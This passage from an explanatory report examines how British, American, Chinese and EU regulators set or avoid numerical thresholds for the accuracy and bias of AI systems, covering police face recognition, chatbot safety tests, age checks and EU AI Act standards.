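- **The supplier had taken care.** A manager from the supplier stated that the training data had roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities. But the company would not release the details, and the force had obtained the statement only because Bridges sued.
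- **The alerts looked even-handed.** An officer had reviewed 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. White people accounted for 98.5% of the false alerts and 98% of the correct ones, so he saw no sign of bias.

The third answer fails because nobody knew the racial makeup of the crowd that walked past the cameras. All but about three of the false alerts were for white people. The rate of false alerts for everyone else would have been about three times the rate for white people if the crowd was 99.5% white, but less than a third of it if the crowd was 95% white. The force could not tell which was closer to the truth because, to protect people's privacy, it deleted the data of those who did not match.

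Nobody had proved that the software was biased, and the lower court had counted this against Bridges. The Court of Appeal thought this reasoning "put the cart before the horse", because the duty is meant to make public bodies check for bias.

### A duty to inquire

Both sides accepted that the equality duty concerns process, not outcome. Bridges therefore only had to show that the force had not taken reasonable steps to learn how large the gap between groups was. He did not need access to the software, or to establish how large a gap would be unlawful.

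The duty's weakness is that once a police force has made its inquiries and rigorously considered the results, it can decide how much weight to give them. A force could find a large gap in error rates between groups, think hard about it and carry on without breaching the duty. The Equality Act's separate ban on indirect discrimination does concern outcomes, because it can require the police to justify a practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage. A claimant would need error rates for each group, which a force's inquiries under the duty help to produce.

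The remedy in *Bridges* was also mild. The judges declared that the force had broken the law but set no test for the software to pass. They hoped that other forces would do everything reasonable to make sure their software had no racial or gender bias.

### Scores and thresholds

Face recognition software turns each face into a set of numbers and calculates a similarity score for each pair of faces. The operator sets a match threshold, and any pair that scores above it produces an alert. The manufacturer usually suggests a value, but most systems let the police change it.

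The true positive identification rate is the share of people on the watchlist whom the system recognises when they pass the camera. The false positive identification rate is the share of people not on the watchlist who set off an alert. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but makes the system miss more people on the watchlist.

It also changes the gap between groups. Suppose that two photographs of different people score 0.30 on average in group A and 0.34 in group B, perhaps because the developer trained the software on fewer faces from group B. If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08, the false matches per 100,000 comparisons are:

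| Match threshold | Group A | Group B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 621 | 2,275 | 1,654 | 3.7 |
| 0.58 | 23 | 135 | 112 | 5.8 |

Raising the threshold prevents far more people from being wrongly flagged in group B than in group A, and the difference between the groups shrinks by more than 90%, but the ratio gets worse. Whether the higher threshold is less biased depends on whether "bias" means the difference or the ratio, much as the hiring tools in New York and Boston could pass one test and fail another. The difference is probably the better guide for the police, because it measures how many extra people the system wrongly flags.

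### The 2023 study

A year after *Bridges*, London's Metropolitan Police obtained government funding to test NEC's NeoFace, the software that it and South Wales Police used. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, ran the tests, and *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports the results.

The researchers could not know the ethnicity, sex and age of everyone in a crowd, so they added test subjects for whom they had this information. In the summer of 2022, these subjects walked through the crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff. The researchers kept them off the police watchlists, saved the footage and later replayed it against a separate list of the subjects' photographs and 178,000 other faces, with equal numbers from each demographic category. False matches are rare, and a list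 more than ten times the usual size gives them more chances to occur.

Mansfield then scaled the results to realistic watchlists. At NeoFace's default threshold of 0.6, the system recognised 89% of the passers-by who were on the watchlist. With 10,000 faces on the watchlist, about 1 in 6,000 other passers-by would set off a false alert, and with 1,000 faces, about 1 in 60,000.

The system recognised Asian women most often and Black women least often, but the differences by sex and ethnicity were not statistically significant. Age did matter, with the system recognising 83% of people under 20 and 90% of everyone else. This was partly because the under-18s all came on the busiest day and taller people hid them from the camera.

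False alerts against the full list depended on the threshold:

- At 0.64 and above there were none.
- At 0.62 one subject set off false alerts.
- At 0.60 seven subjects did, with no statistically significant imbalance between groups.
- At 0.58 and 0.56 there were more, and a significant imbalance began to appear, with more Black subjects affected than Asian or white ones.

Mansfield called the system's false alerts "equitable" at thresholds of 0.6 and above, and advised the police to stay in that range where possible. The advice is sound, since a higher threshold means fewer false alerts for everyone. But "equitable" is harder to justify at 0.6, because the seven people who triggered false alerts are too few to reveal anything but an extreme imbalance. If three ethnic groups were equal in size and equally prone to false alerts, at least five of the seven would still come from a single group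 about 14% of the time. As with hiring tools tested on few applicants, a significance test could miss even a fivefold difference.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, raised another objection, telling MPs that the study was "a snapshot of a single version of a single system", according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. This matters because NEC releases a new version of its algorithm about once a year.

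Guidance from the College of Policing, which sets professional standards for English and Welsh forces, does contain one number, advising that the false alert rate should be 0.1% or less in most scenarios. NeoFace met this easily at its default setting. But the figure is for the whole crowd, so it does not limit the gap between groups. Suppose 10,000 people pass a camera, 1,000 of them Black, and the system produces ten false alerts. The overall rate is 0.1%, which is within the guidance. If nine of the ten people are Black, the rate for Black passers-by is 0.9%, about 80 times the rate for everyone else.

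### The Police National Database

Police also search stored photographs for a suspect's face after a crime. The 2023 study tested NeoFace on this task, and the correct person was the top match every time. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* summarised this as "no demographic performance variation". But the researchers counted only searches for people whose photographs were in the database, and an innocent person is in greater danger when police search for somebody who isn't in it.

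In December 2025 the government published a test that covered such searches. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) had examined the software behind the Police National Database, made by the German company Cognitec, using the faces collected in 2022. At one of the lower thresholds, the share of these searches that wrongly returned a match was:

| Person searched for | False positive identification rate |
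|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

When the person was not in the database, about one in 2,500 searches for a white person produced a wrong match, compared with one in ten searches for a Black woman. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap this large.

Police leaders had known about the problem since September 2024, according to documents obtained by the Guardian and Liberty Investigates. They raised the threshold to reduce the bias, but reversed the decision a month later after forces complained of losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost matches would have been wrong, so investigations lost less than the drop implies, but its size explains why forces objected.

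The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* stated that police chiefs had updated their equality assessments and that training and working practices protected the public. It also asked the police inspectorate to investigate. DIGIT reported that police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, knew of no individual case in which the bias had caused harm, but attributed this more to luck than to design.

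After *Bridges*, a human check cannot replace an inquiry into bias. The check may still be a good safeguard once the police know the error rates, and its value can be measured. The 2023 study left operators out, so it could not show how many false matches they would catch or whether they do equally well with faces of every ethnicity. Forensic laboratories have the same gap in their evidence about second examiners.

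NPL has since tested other systems on the same faces, including Idemia's algorithm for a new national search service and Corsight's live system. Essex Police (2026) said the Corsight results and those of a second study had helped it choose a threshold. Each force is therefore partly responsible for setting the standard its own system must meet.

ISO/IEC 19795-10, an international standard published in 2024, covers how testers should define demographic groups, estimate differences in performance between them and report the results. It sets no limit on those differences, so a laboratory could follow it exactly and report a hundredfold gap, and somebody else would still have to decide whether that was acceptable. NPL's British tests follow Parts 1 and 2 of the same series, which deal with biometric testing in general.

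### A failed challenge and a promised law

In February 2024, Metropolitan Police officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, after face recognition software matched him to a picture of his brother. They threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, brought the next major case, which challenged the force's September 2024 policy but did not directly concern bias.

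The claimants lost in the High Court's *R (Thompson and Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026). They argued that the police's face recognition policy was too vague, a complaint similar to the one that led a court to strike down Montana's speed limit. Human rights law requires rules whose application people can foresee and that prevent arbitrary decisions. The policy allowed cameras only at crime hotspots, at protected events and sites, or where intelligence suggested that a wanted person would be. Police could identify hotspots partly from "operational experience", which the judges took to mean the organisation's evidence, not an officer's hunch.

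The claimants did not rely on the equality duty, and the evidence in the case did not persuade the judges that discrimination made the policy unlawful. Page (2026) observed in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. One is whether the force's checks for bias satisfy *Bridges*. LBC reported that both claimants said they would try to take the case further.

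On November 4, 2026, the government announced a specific law on police face recognition in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The law would require rigorous, independent testing of police technology for bias by age, sex and race. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules. The law would make the general duty to inquire an explicit duty to test, but the announcement gave no maximum for error rates or for the gap between groups.

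The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) and asked who would decide whether a particular technology was acceptable. The government had not yet put the bill before Parliament when the commissioner issued the statement on November 17. Eight days later, MPs opened an inquiry into police technology (Home Affairs Committee, *New inquiry*, 2026).

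The government's announcement also described a new search algorithm as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". In December 2025, the Home Office had made the much more cautious claim that a new algorithm had no statistically significant bias. An American company got into trouble for a claim much like the one in the announcement.

### When the vendor sets the threshold

IntelliVision, a Californian company, sold face recognition software for home security systems and advertised it as having "zero gender or racial bias". In a December 2024 complaint, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American law against deceptive advertising, alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for the claim and that US government tests had found error rates that varied with people's sex and region of birth. IntelliVision had also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces,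 but according to the FTC, it had used pictures of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them.

IntelliVision had promised no bias, so nobody had to decide how much bias the law allows, but the word "bias" was still ambiguous. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, supported the case but wrote separately that unequal error rates are not necessarily bias. In his view, IntelliVision could have defined the word but did not, so it needed evidence that its claim was true under every meaning customers might reasonably give the word. This approach makes a company that uses the word "unbiased" responsible for its unclear meaning.

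The settlement, which became final in January 2025, avoids the ambiguity by naming what the company must be able to prove. IntelliVision may not make claims about accuracy, or about how performance compares between sexes, ethnicities and skin tones, without "competent and reliable testing". Qualified people must carry out and evaluate the tests objectively, using methods that experts generally accept as accurate and reliable. That last condition resembles the *Frye* test for scientific evidence. The company must record:

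- the dates, methods and results of all tests
- the source and number of the images, and of the different people in them
- any technique used to alter the images, for example to change the lighting or angle
- information about demographics and skin tone, if it collected any
- anything that supports, qualifies or contradicts the results

Counting people as well as images stops a company from presenting many versions of one face as a large sample. The last item makes it harder to keep only the favourable results. The order sets no maximum gap between groups, so the threshold still depends on what IntelliVision advertises. The company will have trouble proving any new claim of "zero" bias, because a finite test can only show that a gap is probably smaller than some amount.

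The FTC used the same approach in 2025, under chairman Ferguson, against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but independent testing found 53% on general-purpose writing, little better than chance. The FTC alleged that the model had been built to classify academic writing, although Workado marketed it for much broader use. The final order, issued that August, requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence for any future claim about how well such a product works.

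Both companies settled, so no court has ruled on the FTC's reasoning. The approach works well against a specific promise, especially a numerical one, but has little effect on a vendor that makes no claim about bias or accuracy. Neither order requires the company to improve its product, and either company could comply by dropping its claim.

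## China's numerical pass marks for chatbots

The British and American authorities that dealt with biased face recognition never said how large a gap between groups would be too large. China has been more willing to set figures. Its standard for chatbots requires companies to show that at least 90% of their model's answers are free of 31 listed risks, nine of which are types of discrimination. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, decided in 2025 not to set a number for how good online age checks must be.

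### From "effective measures" to percentages

The legal duties come from the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 4 requires companies to take "effective measures" to prevent discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex, age or health, and to increase the "accuracy and reliability" of generated content. It sets no threshold for either. The authorities can warn a company that breaks the rules or order it to fix the problem. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend its service.

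Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must also carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), a technical document from the national standards committee TC260, set the sample sizes and pass marks for that assessment.

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, turned most of this into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect that November with the same pass marks. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but one of its stated purposes is to support filing. Its drafters included government institutes, universities and companies such as Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre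 that translated the standard, questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

### How the test works

The standard first lists the 31 risks, in five groups:

- eight violations of "socialist core values", including inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting ethnic hatred and spreading false and harmful information
- nine types of discrimination: by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation or health, and any other type
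- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation or invasion of privacy
- two risks that matter for sensitive services such as medical information: grossly inaccurate content, and content that is not grossly wrong but does not help the user

The company then prepares its test materials:

- **Keywords:** at least 10,000, with 200 or more for each risk in the first group and 100 or more for each type of discrimination. The company updates them weekly.
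- **Test questions:** at least 2,000, with 50 or more for each risk in the first two groups and 20 or more for each of the others. The company updates these and the two sets below monthly.
- **Questions the model should refuse:** at least 500, with 20 or more for each risk in the first two groups.
- **Questions the model should answer:** at least 500, with 20 or more on each of a list of topics that includes China's political system, its history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health.

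In the tests, people judge some samples, and software checks others by searching for keywords or using a classifier, a model that sorts content into categories.

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Not specified | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, judged by people | 4,000 items of each kind, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
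| Training data, judged by software | 10% of each kind | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers, judged by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Answers, judged by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

TC260-003 had required separate samples of 1,000 answers for the keyword check and the classifier check. The last two tests complement each other because a model that refused every sensitive question would pass the first and fail the second.

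The 90% pass mark applies to the model's output before the company's filters remove anything, so users may see fewer bad answers than the score implies.

Accuracy and reliability, which the Interim Measures name, have no pass mark of their own. An assessor only checks that the company has rules and technical measures for improving them. The standard defines "reliability" as content being well structured and useful to the user. A general chatbot that often gets dates wrong could therefore pass.

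Under TC260-003, a company may do the assessment itself or hire an outside body. The company marks each requirement as met, not met or not applicable, attaches evidence, and submits the report when it files. If it did the assessment itself, the people responsible for the company, the safety assessment and the legal assessment must all sign. If some requirements are not met, the overall result is "partially met" and the company must explain why, though it can argue that other measures achieve the same effect. Neither document specifies which results the authorities must reject, so a score of 89% does not automatically keep a chatbot off the market.

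### How often an 89% system passes

If a company draws 1,000 questions at random from a very large pool, and the model's true rate of acceptable answers is 89%, the model should give about 890 acceptable answers, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.89 × 0.11), or 9.9. The pass mark of 900 is only about one standard deviation higher, so the model will sometimes pass by chance. The exact probability of passing is the sum of C(1,000, *k*) × 0.89^*k* × 0.11^(1,000 − *k*) for every *k* from 900 to 1,000, where C(1,000, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions from 1,000.

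| True rate | Chance of passing one check | Chance of passing both |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 53% | 28% |
| 91% | 88% | 77% |

The last column assumes that the human and software checks use independent samples and that both judge every answer correctly. Requiring a system to pass both checks makes the test stricter than the pass mark alone suggests. A system with a true score of 91%, which is above the mark, would fail nearly a quarter of the time. A system at 87% would pass even a single check less than 1% of the time, so the sample is large enough to catch systems well below the mark.

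The decision rule is simple acceptance, with no allowance for uncertainty. A guard band that put the whole 95% confidence interval above the threshold would require 919 acceptable answers. Neither document limits the number of attempts. If a company takes both checks up to five times, with fresh questions each time, a system that answers acceptably 89% of the time has about a 13% chance of passing at least once, up from 3% for a single attempt.

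### What the percentages leave open

Sampling error is a small problem compared with the company writing both the questions and the criteria for judging the answers. Two companies could both report 95% on questions of very different difficulty, and the scores would not show which chatbot was safer. The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. It does not require different questions for the final assessment, and this weakens the test's validity.

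The legal status of the test details is also weak. The 90% pass mark is in the main text of the 2025 standard, but the sample sizes, the refusal tests and the list of risks are in appendices marked "for reference". In TC260-003, the minimum sizes of the question banks were only recommendations, and falling short of them did not affect the overall result.

A single pass mark for 31 risks can hide a serious failure on one of them. In a bank of 2,000 questions, as few as 50 might concern sex discrimination. A chatbot that gave a sexist answer to all 50 would lose only 2.5 percentage points. All nine types of discrimination together need only 450 questions, so a chatbot could fail 200 of those and still score 90% if it passed every other question. A separate pass mark for each group of risks would fix this, though each group would need a bigger sample.

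The total also combines discrimination with political censorship. An accurate answer about a government failure might count as harming the national image, and it would then lower the score as much as a racist answer. A score of 92% is therefore poor evidence that a model is unbiased, because the other 8% could be failures of either kind. Companies can't avoid politics altogether, because there are some political questions their models must answer. But a chatbot that answers a question about Chinese history must still avoid the listed political risks, which pushes it towards the official account.

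### Ofcom's four criteria

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires pornography sites to use age checks that are "highly effective" at determining whether a user is a child. The duty applied from January 2025 to sites that publish their own pornography and from July 2025 to those that host users' content. Ofcom's *Age Assurance and Children’s Access* (2025) divides "highly effective" into four criteria:

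| Criterion | Meaning | What a site should do |
|---|---|---|
| Technically accurate | The method determines age correctly in laboratory tests | Evaluate it with suitable metrics |
| Robust | It determines age correctly in actual use | Test it in several environments and counter tricks that children can easily use |
| Reliable | Its results are reproducible and come from trustworthy evidence | Test and monitor any AI, and check the source of the data |
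| Fair | It avoids or minimises bias and discriminatory outcomes | Test or train any AI on data as diverse as its users, and compare error rates between groups |

"Reliable" here mostly means repeatable, whereas the Chinese standard's "reliability" means usefulness.

Ofcom did set some firm rules about methods. According to Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act*, photo-ID matching, credit card checks and software that estimates age from a face can all be highly effective. Asking users to state their age cannot be highly effective, and neither can taking a debit card payment, because children can have debit cards. Sites that estimate age must also set a "challenge age" above 18 and ask anyone who looks younger than that for further proof. The Children's Commissioner for England suggested 25 or 30, but Ofcom left the figure to each site because the right figure depends on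 how accurate the software is.

### Why Ofcom set no threshold

Ofcom's main reason was a lack of comparable evidence. A face-based method's score can vary with image quality, facial expression, sex and skin tone, so it depends heavily on which photographs the tester uses. There was no agreed test and no industry performance standard. Ofcom also thought an early threshold could soon be out of date and exclude methods that were improving quickly. It added that a single number could not capture all four criteria, a position supported by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator.

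Many respondents disagreed. Two campaign groups and the Age Verification Providers Association, which represents companies that sell age checks, predicted a "race to the bottom". Some members of techUK, a technology trade body, said sites might struggle to comply without percentages. The Age Check Certification Scheme, which tests these products, argued that enough evidence already existed, citing a 2023 report that Ofcom and the ICO had published. Others thought Parliament had expected something close to proof beyond reasonable doubt.

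The critics proposed different thresholds:

- The children's charity NSPCC wanted checks to identify 95% of under-18s correctly.
- The Age Verification Providers Association wanted them to stop more than 95% of under-18s and more than 99% of under-16s.
- The Age Check Certification Scheme proposed "classification accuracy" of 99%.
- Barnardo's, another children's charity, suggested 99.91%, based on a report by Yoti, which sells age checks.

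The 99% proposal could be weaker than the 95% one, for the same reason that 99.8% accuracy meant little for the skin-cancer app. If 500 of a site's 10,000 visitors are children and "classification accuracy" covers all visitors, 99% allows 100 mistakes, and all 100 could be children the site lets in. The NSPCC's 95% threshold would allow at most 25 children through. Ofcom admitted that its consultation had confused metrics (what is measured) with thresholds (the score required).

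Testing is another obstacle. Match Group, which owns dating apps, pointed out that most services have no worldwide sample of underage people on which to test their age checks. Small sites would probably have to rely on their suppliers' figures.

### Enforcement since July 2025

Ofcom started by opening its *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content* (2025) in January 2025, and planned to extend it when the wider duties began that July. In June 2026 it fined the owner of the site FTVGirls £80,000 (McGrady, *FTVGirls Owner Fined £80,000 by Ofcom for AV Failures*, 2026). In July it fined the operator of Fapello.com £630,000 (McGrady, *Ofcom Fines Operator of Fapello.com £630,000 for AV 'Failings'*, 2026). In September it fined another provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring a request for information (Ofcom, 2026). The provider's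 site then introduced checks.

A regulator doesn't need a threshold to punish a site that has no age checks, but cases will be harder when a site has checks that let some children through. Later in September, Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into the age checks of Aylo, the company that runs Pornhub. If that case depends on how well the checks work, Ofcom will have to decide how many failures are too many, and Aylo could object that nobody had told it the limit.

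Age checks have become more common. Between July and December 2025, 32 services completed over 69 million checks, 23 times as many as in the previous six months, according to MLex's *UK age checks expand rapidly but child safety gaps persist, Ofcom says* (2026). Among children asked to verify their age, the share who encountered a highly effective check rose from 25% in July 2025 to 43% in January 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom warns that tougher action is needed on age assurance* (2026). These figures measure how widely the checks are used, not how accurate they are. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance*, published in July 2026, contains early findings but no final conclusions about effectiveness.

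The main limit on enforcement may be the difficulty of policing services, rather than the choice of thresholds. Ofcom's *Children's passive online measurement* estimates that people in the UK visit around 20,000 pornography services. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's online safety director to a House of Lords committee, explains that fines are hard to collect from foreign sites with no British assets. Ofcom also cannot get a court to block a site merely for not paying a fine.

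### For and against fixed numbers

The best argument for a number is that it gives fair notice, and Montana's speed limit was struck down for failing to do so. Numbers also take less work to enforce, which matters with 20,000 sites. For example, users must have a "convenient" way to stop a company from training on what they type, and the Chinese standard suggests that this means no more than four clicks. Anybody can check that in a minute. A number also makes a value judgement public. A 95% threshold would mean accepting that one child in 20 gets through, and a regulator can avoid defending such a figure by not setting a number.

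The best argument against numerical pass marks is that a number means little without a fixed test. In *Chrysler*, the injury limits were precise, but the crash dummy's neck was loosely specified. China's 90% has a similar weakness because each company writes its own questions. If Ofcom had set a 95% pass mark for age checks in January 2025, suppliers could have reached it by testing on well-lit photographs of young children and middle-aged adults.

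Numerical limits can also stay in force after the technology they were written for has changed. China's main pass marks did not change between February 2024 and April 2025, although chatbots improved a great deal. But standards bodies can revise such limits. TC260-003 told companies to act against users who entered illegal or unhealthy content three times in a row or five times in a day, and the 2025 standard lets each company choose the limits.

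Ofcom's caution was reasonable in 2025, but it is mainly a reason to first develop a common test that uses the same faces and metric for every supplier. The National Physical Laboratory has already done something similar for police face recognition. With such a test, Ofcom could set separate thresholds for younger and older children and keep the other three criteria. Daniel Fitter, an Ofcom official, has said numerical thresholds "may play a role" over time, according to Biometric Update's *Start assessments now and consider age assurance robustness*. But the joint statement Ofcom and the ICO issued in March 2026 repeated the four criteria without explaining exactly how to assess them, as PC Gamer's *UK regulators explain what highly effective age assurance* observed.

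## The EU AI Act: "appropriate" accuracy and managed bias

The EU's AI Act, like Ofcom's guidance on age checks, requires good performance without giving a figure. The Act covers many more kinds of system, from exam grading to border control. EU legislators expected standards bodies to supply the detail, as they had for products such as lawnmowers and building stone. The standards are late, and in 2026 the EU postponed the Act's main requirements by a year or more.

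### What the Act requires

A system is high-risk under the Act if its use appears on a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. It is also high-risk if it belongs to a product, such as many medical devices, that EU law already requires an outside body to assess. The Act gives most of the duties to the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. Four parts of the Act matter most for accuracy and bias:

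- Article 9 requires the provider to test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose.
- Article 10 requires data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must examine the data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take "appropriate measures" against those it finds.
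- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. A robust system copes with errors, faults and unexpected inputs. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs become its future training data.
- Annex IV lists what the technical documentation must contain, including the metrics, the reasons they suit the system, its expected overall accuracy and its accuracy for particular groups of people.

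The Act requires the provider to choose an "appropriate" threshold before testing but does not specify how high it must be.

"Accuracy" also has an unusual meaning here. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain, the Commission defined it in its request for standards as a system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed", and warned against confusing it with statistical accuracy. Under this definition, a cancer detector that never finds cancer is not accurate, even if most of its answers are correct. But the definition makes "accurate" mean little more than "works well enough", and a company still has to choose a statistic to show that its system does.

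### Who checks

Under Article 43, providers assess most of the listed uses themselves, with no outside body involved, though national authorities can inspect the documentation later.

Biometric systems, such as the face recognition software that police use, are a partial exception. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside assessor approved by a national government. So while there is no harmonised standard for accuracy, a face recognition company needs an outside assessment. Once there are standards for all the requirements, a company that follows them can assess itself, even if the accuracy standard sets no minimum accuracy.

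A provider that breaches the high-risk requirements risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). Giving the authorities misleading information can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%. An authority can more easily punish a company for reporting a false score than for a low one, because it can prove a score false without first deciding what "appropriate" means.

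### Four choices for a melanoma detector

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four decisions behind any claim that a system is accurate enough: which metric to use, how to balance several metrics, which data to test on, and where to set the threshold. Their running example is a melanoma detector.

Suppose a clinic examines 10,000 people, of whom 100 have melanoma. The table compares a program that always answers "healthy" with two imaginary detectors, one that gives warnings readily and one that gives them sparingly.

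| | Always "healthy" | Cautious | Sparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found, out of 100 | 0 | 95 | 70 |
| Healthy people flagged, out of 9,900 | 0 | 990 | 99 |
| Accuracy: share of all answers that are right | 99.0% | 90.1% | 98.7% |
| Precision: share of flagged people who have melanoma | None flagged | 8.8% | 41.4% |
| Balanced accuracy: average of the shares of sick and healthy people judged correctly | 50.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
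| F1 score: harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0% | 16.0% | 52.0% |

The useless program scores highest on plain accuracy, the cautious detector on balanced accuracy, and the sparing detector on the F1 score. All three metrics are common, and a provider could honestly report whichever suits its product. Annex IV requires providers to justify their choice, but neither the Act nor existing technical standards prescribe a metric for a particular use or set criteria for a good justification.

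Combining metrics can hide a value judgement. Developers can adjust the F score with a parameter, β, that gives more weight to recall, the share of melanomas found:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β at 2, a common choice when recall matters more, the sparing detector still scores higher, at 62% to 32%. The cautious one overtakes it only when β passes about 4.9, and few people reading the technical documentation could tell what that number means for patients. The raw counts are clearer. The cautious detector finds 25 more melanomas and causes 891 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if finding a melanoma is worth about 36 needless examinations, which doctors and patients can debate. Reporting each metric separately makes the trade-off visible, but the provider then needs a threshold for each one, and setting a strict threshold for recall and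 a loose one for precision requires the same judgement.

The choice of test data affects the group figures most. If 5% of the clinic's patients have dark skin, and melanoma is as common among them as among everyone else, the test will include about five of their melanomas. A detector that finds four of the five has a recall of 80% for this group, with a 95% confidence interval from 28% to 99%. The provider could put the 80% in its documentation, but an inspector could learn almost nothing from it. Measuring a recall of 90% to within five percentage points takes about 140 melanomas from the group. At these rates, a provider that chose people at random would need to test about 280,000 people, so in practice it has to seek out melanoma cases from the group.

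Developers often use stratified sampling, which keeps the share of each group the same in the training and test data. This works well for one or two characteristics. When sex, age, ethnicity and diagnosis are combined, many combinations contain very few people, so developers tend to match each characteristic separately. A test set can then have the right share of women and of dark-skinned patients but almost no dark-skinned women. Less obvious differences also matter, such as which camera took each image.

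A developer can estimate the uncertainty of a score by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the test data and measuring how much the score varies. If the data include several photographs of each patient, the developer should resample patients rather than photographs, or the confidence interval will usually be too narrow. Neither Article 15 nor Annex IV requires a confidence interval.

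The natural way to set the threshold is to compare the software with dermatologists, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether the comparison should be with the average dermatologist or the best. If the software does something no person did before, there is no human performance to compare it with, so somebody has to decide directly how much harm is tolerable.

Suppose the provider sets a threshold of 90% recall because dermatologists achieve that. The cautious detector found 95 of 100 melanomas, with an interval from 89% to 98%. It passes under simple acceptance, but fails if the whole interval must meet the threshold. The Act does not specify which decision rule to use.

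### The standards so far

CEN and CENELEC gave the drafting to a joint committee, JTC 21, which they had set up in 2021. These are its main documents on quality, accuracy and bias ("prEN" marks a draft European standard):

| Document | Subject | What it asks of a provider | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management | Set up, maintain and keep improving a management system for its AI work | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
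| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Choose, measure and validate accuracy metrics, and document them | Draft |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Assess whether performance holds up under disturbances | Draft |
| prEN 18281 | Computer vision | Use set methods to evaluate systems that interpret images | Draft |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Assess and treat bias in data and models | Draft |
| prEN 18284 | Datasets | Measure whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct | Draft |
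| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | Follow a common framework for assessment | Draft |

The parts of prEN 18229 were renumbered during 2026. In February, Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). By July, Part 1 had been split into Parts 1, 2 and 3, as Luxembourg's standards body showed in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). Accuracy is now Part 4 and robustness is Part 5, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* from DIN, the German standards body, which opened its projects for both on August 4. Compliance guides from early 2026 that cite prEN 18229-2 for accuracy therefore refer to the wrong document. DIN itself still lists Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", although the abstract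 for that part describes a standard on transparency.

None of the published scopes mentions a numerical threshold. The committee's confidentiality rules keep most of the text from outsiders until a public enquiry. However, StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes Part 4 as "not specific to any particular sector", so a minimum accuracy level is unlikely. The computer vision standard is more relevant to the melanoma detector, but it covers evaluation methods. Its counterpart for language, ISO/IEC 23282, explains how to select, carry out and interpret evaluations. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect even such task-specific documents to leave the value judgements to providers.

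EN 18286 is further along because it covers the company rather than the product. Complying with it gives a company a presumption of conformity with the Act's requirement to run a quality management system. A company with excellent procedures for approving tests can still approve a detector that misses 30% of melanomas.

The European Commission has said it will check whether the AI standards "offer a guaranteed level of protection" before it cites them. That will be hard to establish for an accuracy standard that sets no minimum. Such a standard can usefully guarantee that somebody measured the system's performance and recorded the result, but the result could be poor.

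### Why the deadline moved

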